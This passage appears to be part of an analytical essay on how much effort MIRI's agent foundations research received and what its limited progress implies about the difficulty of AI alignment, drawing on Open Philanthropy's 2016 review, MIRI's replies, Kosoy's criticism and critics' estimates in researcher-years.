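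Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers and staff then discussed their impressions for a day.

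Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews.

Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI, and some thought progress would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less confident about the agenda's relevance than about MIRI's progress. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

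Open Philanthropy compared all the output it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. By the central narrow count, MIRI's staff put 6.6 researcher-years into agent foundations from January 2015 to June 2016. If the five results were all they produced, then by Open Philanthropy's comparison each researcher-year yielded roughly what such a student might produce in 0.15 to 0.45 years.

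But the five results were only part of MIRI's output, which included ten papers on its research agendas released between January 2015 and March 2016. The selection also favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, and left out MIRI's best paper by academic standards. If the reviewed work was half of the total, the rate doubles to between 0.3 and 0.9. Across the original and doubled rates, MIRI's 43 researcher-years would be worth between 7 and 39 student-years. The conversion could also overstate what MIRI's staff produced, because three of the five results had authors who were not yet on the payroll or never joined it.

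On this measure, the effort was even smaller than the staffing records suggest, so the failure is weaker evidence that the problems are very hard. But hard problems can also make able researchers look unproductive. The comparison would show whether the effort was small or the problems were hard only if Open Philanthropy had known what a graduate student could achieve on the same problems.

### MIRI's reply

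Before the reviews, Soares gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one precursor paper to logical induction good, and a 20% chance for the other. He expected them to accept the mathematics but doubt that it was hard or useful. Afterwards he agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone, and said MIRI valued them for the unexpected conflict between their methods. His forecast shows that he understood how outsiders would see the papers, but it does not show that the outsiders were wrong.

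Soares thought MIRI's best results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He thought some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual methods of computer science without being especially hard. This view is almost the opposite of the claim that the problems are extraordinarily difficult.

In an email that Soares included with his reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that technical difficulty was a poor measure of progress. He counted it as progress when people stopped joking about the danger of holding an AI's off switch and recognised it as an open problem. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to being switched off failed completely, but Yudkowsky thought anyone who understood it was much better prepared than before. He expected usable techniques to have cores so simple that reviewers who had not spent years on the problem would think they could have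 come up with them.

Yudkowsky could be right, since good ideas often look obvious afterwards. But so do some trivial ones, and his argument does little to help an outsider tell them apart. Soares acknowledged that mathematical intuitions about which questions to pursue are very hard to explain. He hoped outsiders could judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively as it built up a record of solving problems or "failing to solve" them.

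Some disagreements were easier to settle. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a main result. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer suggested that a standard learning algorithm might have worked just as well. Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to defeat that algorithm.

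Open Philanthropy became more favourable towards MIRI after MIRI wrote up logical induction. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this followed a very positive review by a machine-learning researcher whom at least one Open Philanthropy adviser rated as outstanding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. One strong result and one respected reviewer thus did much to improve its view of MIRI's technical work, but a good theorem could not settle its separate doubts about whether the agenda mattered for AI safety.

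### What MIRI said about its own record

In December 2020, MIRI said that a research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The push aimed to find practical new foundations for AI that could be aligned, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. People sometimes quote the statement as a verdict on agent foundations, which was a separate line of work. A MIRI representative later confirmed that the institute was cutting back the newer directions and that agent foundations work was continuing.

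MIRI's reports on the newer work became less optimistic between 2018 and 2020. In 2018, it described its progress as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. In December 2019, it quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he felt less confused every week. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus.

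Soares felt that a project was making steady progress, but he gave up on it within about a year. This is a reason not to rely on how research feels to the people doing it. It also supports his and Yudkowsky's later claim that people can easily mistake false progress for real progress, at least in this kind of work.

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because of his team's execution, the inherent difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. By the staffing estimates, the project used at most about 38 researcher-years between 2018 and 2020, nearly as many as MIRI spent on agent foundations in its whole history. If the project's own leader could not tell these causes apart, outsiders are unlikely to do so for agent foundations from MIRI's public record.

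Soares also gave time pressure as a reason for stopping. He thought that when work goes too slowly to meet a deadline, researchers do better to switch to something with a real chance of finishing.

Time pressure is even more prominent in MIRI's 2024 strategy update. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of its researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

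Even a moderate view of the difficulty leads to pessimism on that schedule. At the recent rate of 17 researcher-years a year, nine years would add about 150 and roughly double the total so far. Someone who initially thought the difficulty could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years would give that doubling about an 11% chance of success. MIRI also made a claim about the difficulty itself, which was that humanity's understanding was vastly below what alignment would probably require.

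### Kosoy's explanation

Kosoy, a researcher MIRI used to pay, thinks MIRI's pessimism did lasting damage to the field. In her view, any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. She thinks MIRI made important progress but missed the chance to make much more.

She blames MIRI's insularity, the excessive influence of its founders' ideas, poor organisation, and hubris that led it to neglect earlier research. When asked for examples of that research, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She has said she didn't feel comfortable criticising MIRI while it was paying her, though it never pressed her to keep quiet.

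The 2016 reviews partly support Kosoy. The reviewer who found gaps in a proof also complained that MIRI had reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Soares conceded that the notation was more unusual than necessary and that his colleagues "aren't natives to this subfield". But he had a good reply about the standard algorithm, which suggests that MIRI sometimes had sound reasons to depart from established methods. Kosoy also has a stake in the question, because her agenda is built on learning theory, but Demski's move towards learning-based theories in late 2018 is some independent evidence for her view.

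If Kosoy is right, MIRI's failure is weaker evidence that the problems are hard than its 43 researcher-years would suggest. If half of that time went into work that a better-organised institute would have avoided, the effective total would be about 21 researcher-years. A problem that takes 50 researcher-years on average to solve would still have a 65% chance of being open after that much work.

### The case that the effort was enough

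A critic commenting on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post thought the institute had already had a fair chance to prove itself. Open Philanthropy had hired academics, assigned someone to study the agenda for 100 hours, and consulted people who had worked with MIRI, but it remained unconvinced. MIRI's answer implied that even experts could appreciate the work only after long conversations with MIRI. The critic doubted that the gap in understanding could be so wide and thought a simpler explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research.

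The critic also looked for signs of quality that did not depend on understanding the mathematics, such as academic publications, collaborations and interest from industry, and found few for an organisation spending about $2 million a year. MIRI had heavily promoted its earlier work on decision theory, but the critic thought that work had had little influence. The critic had complained about a lack of tangible achievements more than four years before, and was disappointed to be repeating it.

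He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not take a more favourable view of MIRI's research, and he lost. The loss counts against his assessment of the research in 2016, when few people had studied logical induction. It does not bear on his broader complaint about output and cost, which concerned MIRI as an institution more than the difficulty of the problems.

Another observer admired much of the work, citing logical induction, *Embedded Agency* and several advances in decision theory, but did not feel that ten years of it had clearly covered a tenth of the distance to a solution. He put his chance of success at perhaps 25% if he had a century to build the field himself. He was not sure that progress can be measured linearly. If it can, and 110 researcher-years covered less than a tenth of the distance, the whole problem would take more than 1,100. At 17 researcher-years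 per year, the rest would take more than half a century.

These arguments are stronger together, and MIRI's own statements add to them. MIRI recruited very able mathematicians and chose questions it thought would allow immediate progress. It missed its benchmark for 2020, and most of its published work in 2018 fell short of Garrabrant's predictions. Soares had said a record of failing to solve the problems would help outsiders judge MIRI's intuitions. Someone who accepts his test can reasonably say that MIRI now has such a record, and that it counts against the programme.

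Others read the same decade differently. One researcher would have felt very good about the field's progress if the field had no deadline. He noted that the physics laboratory CERN spends about €1.2 billion a year, which he thought was more than everyone had spent on AI safety research and governance in twenty years. Another participant thought humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt, because progress on deep technical problems usually takes a large group of researchers, someone with a once-in-a-generation talent, or both.

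The critics have a good case against the more optimistic expectations. If the problems took standard researchers 50 researcher-years on average, 110 researcher-years would have failed to solve them only 11% of the time. The missed benchmark is also a reason to distrust MIRI's forecasts. But a problem that takes 1,100 researcher-years on average would still be open after 110 about 90% of the time, so failure was likely even at the second observer's lower limit. His argument depends mainly on his judgement that the results go less than a tenth of the way to a solution, and people who know the work well disagree about that.
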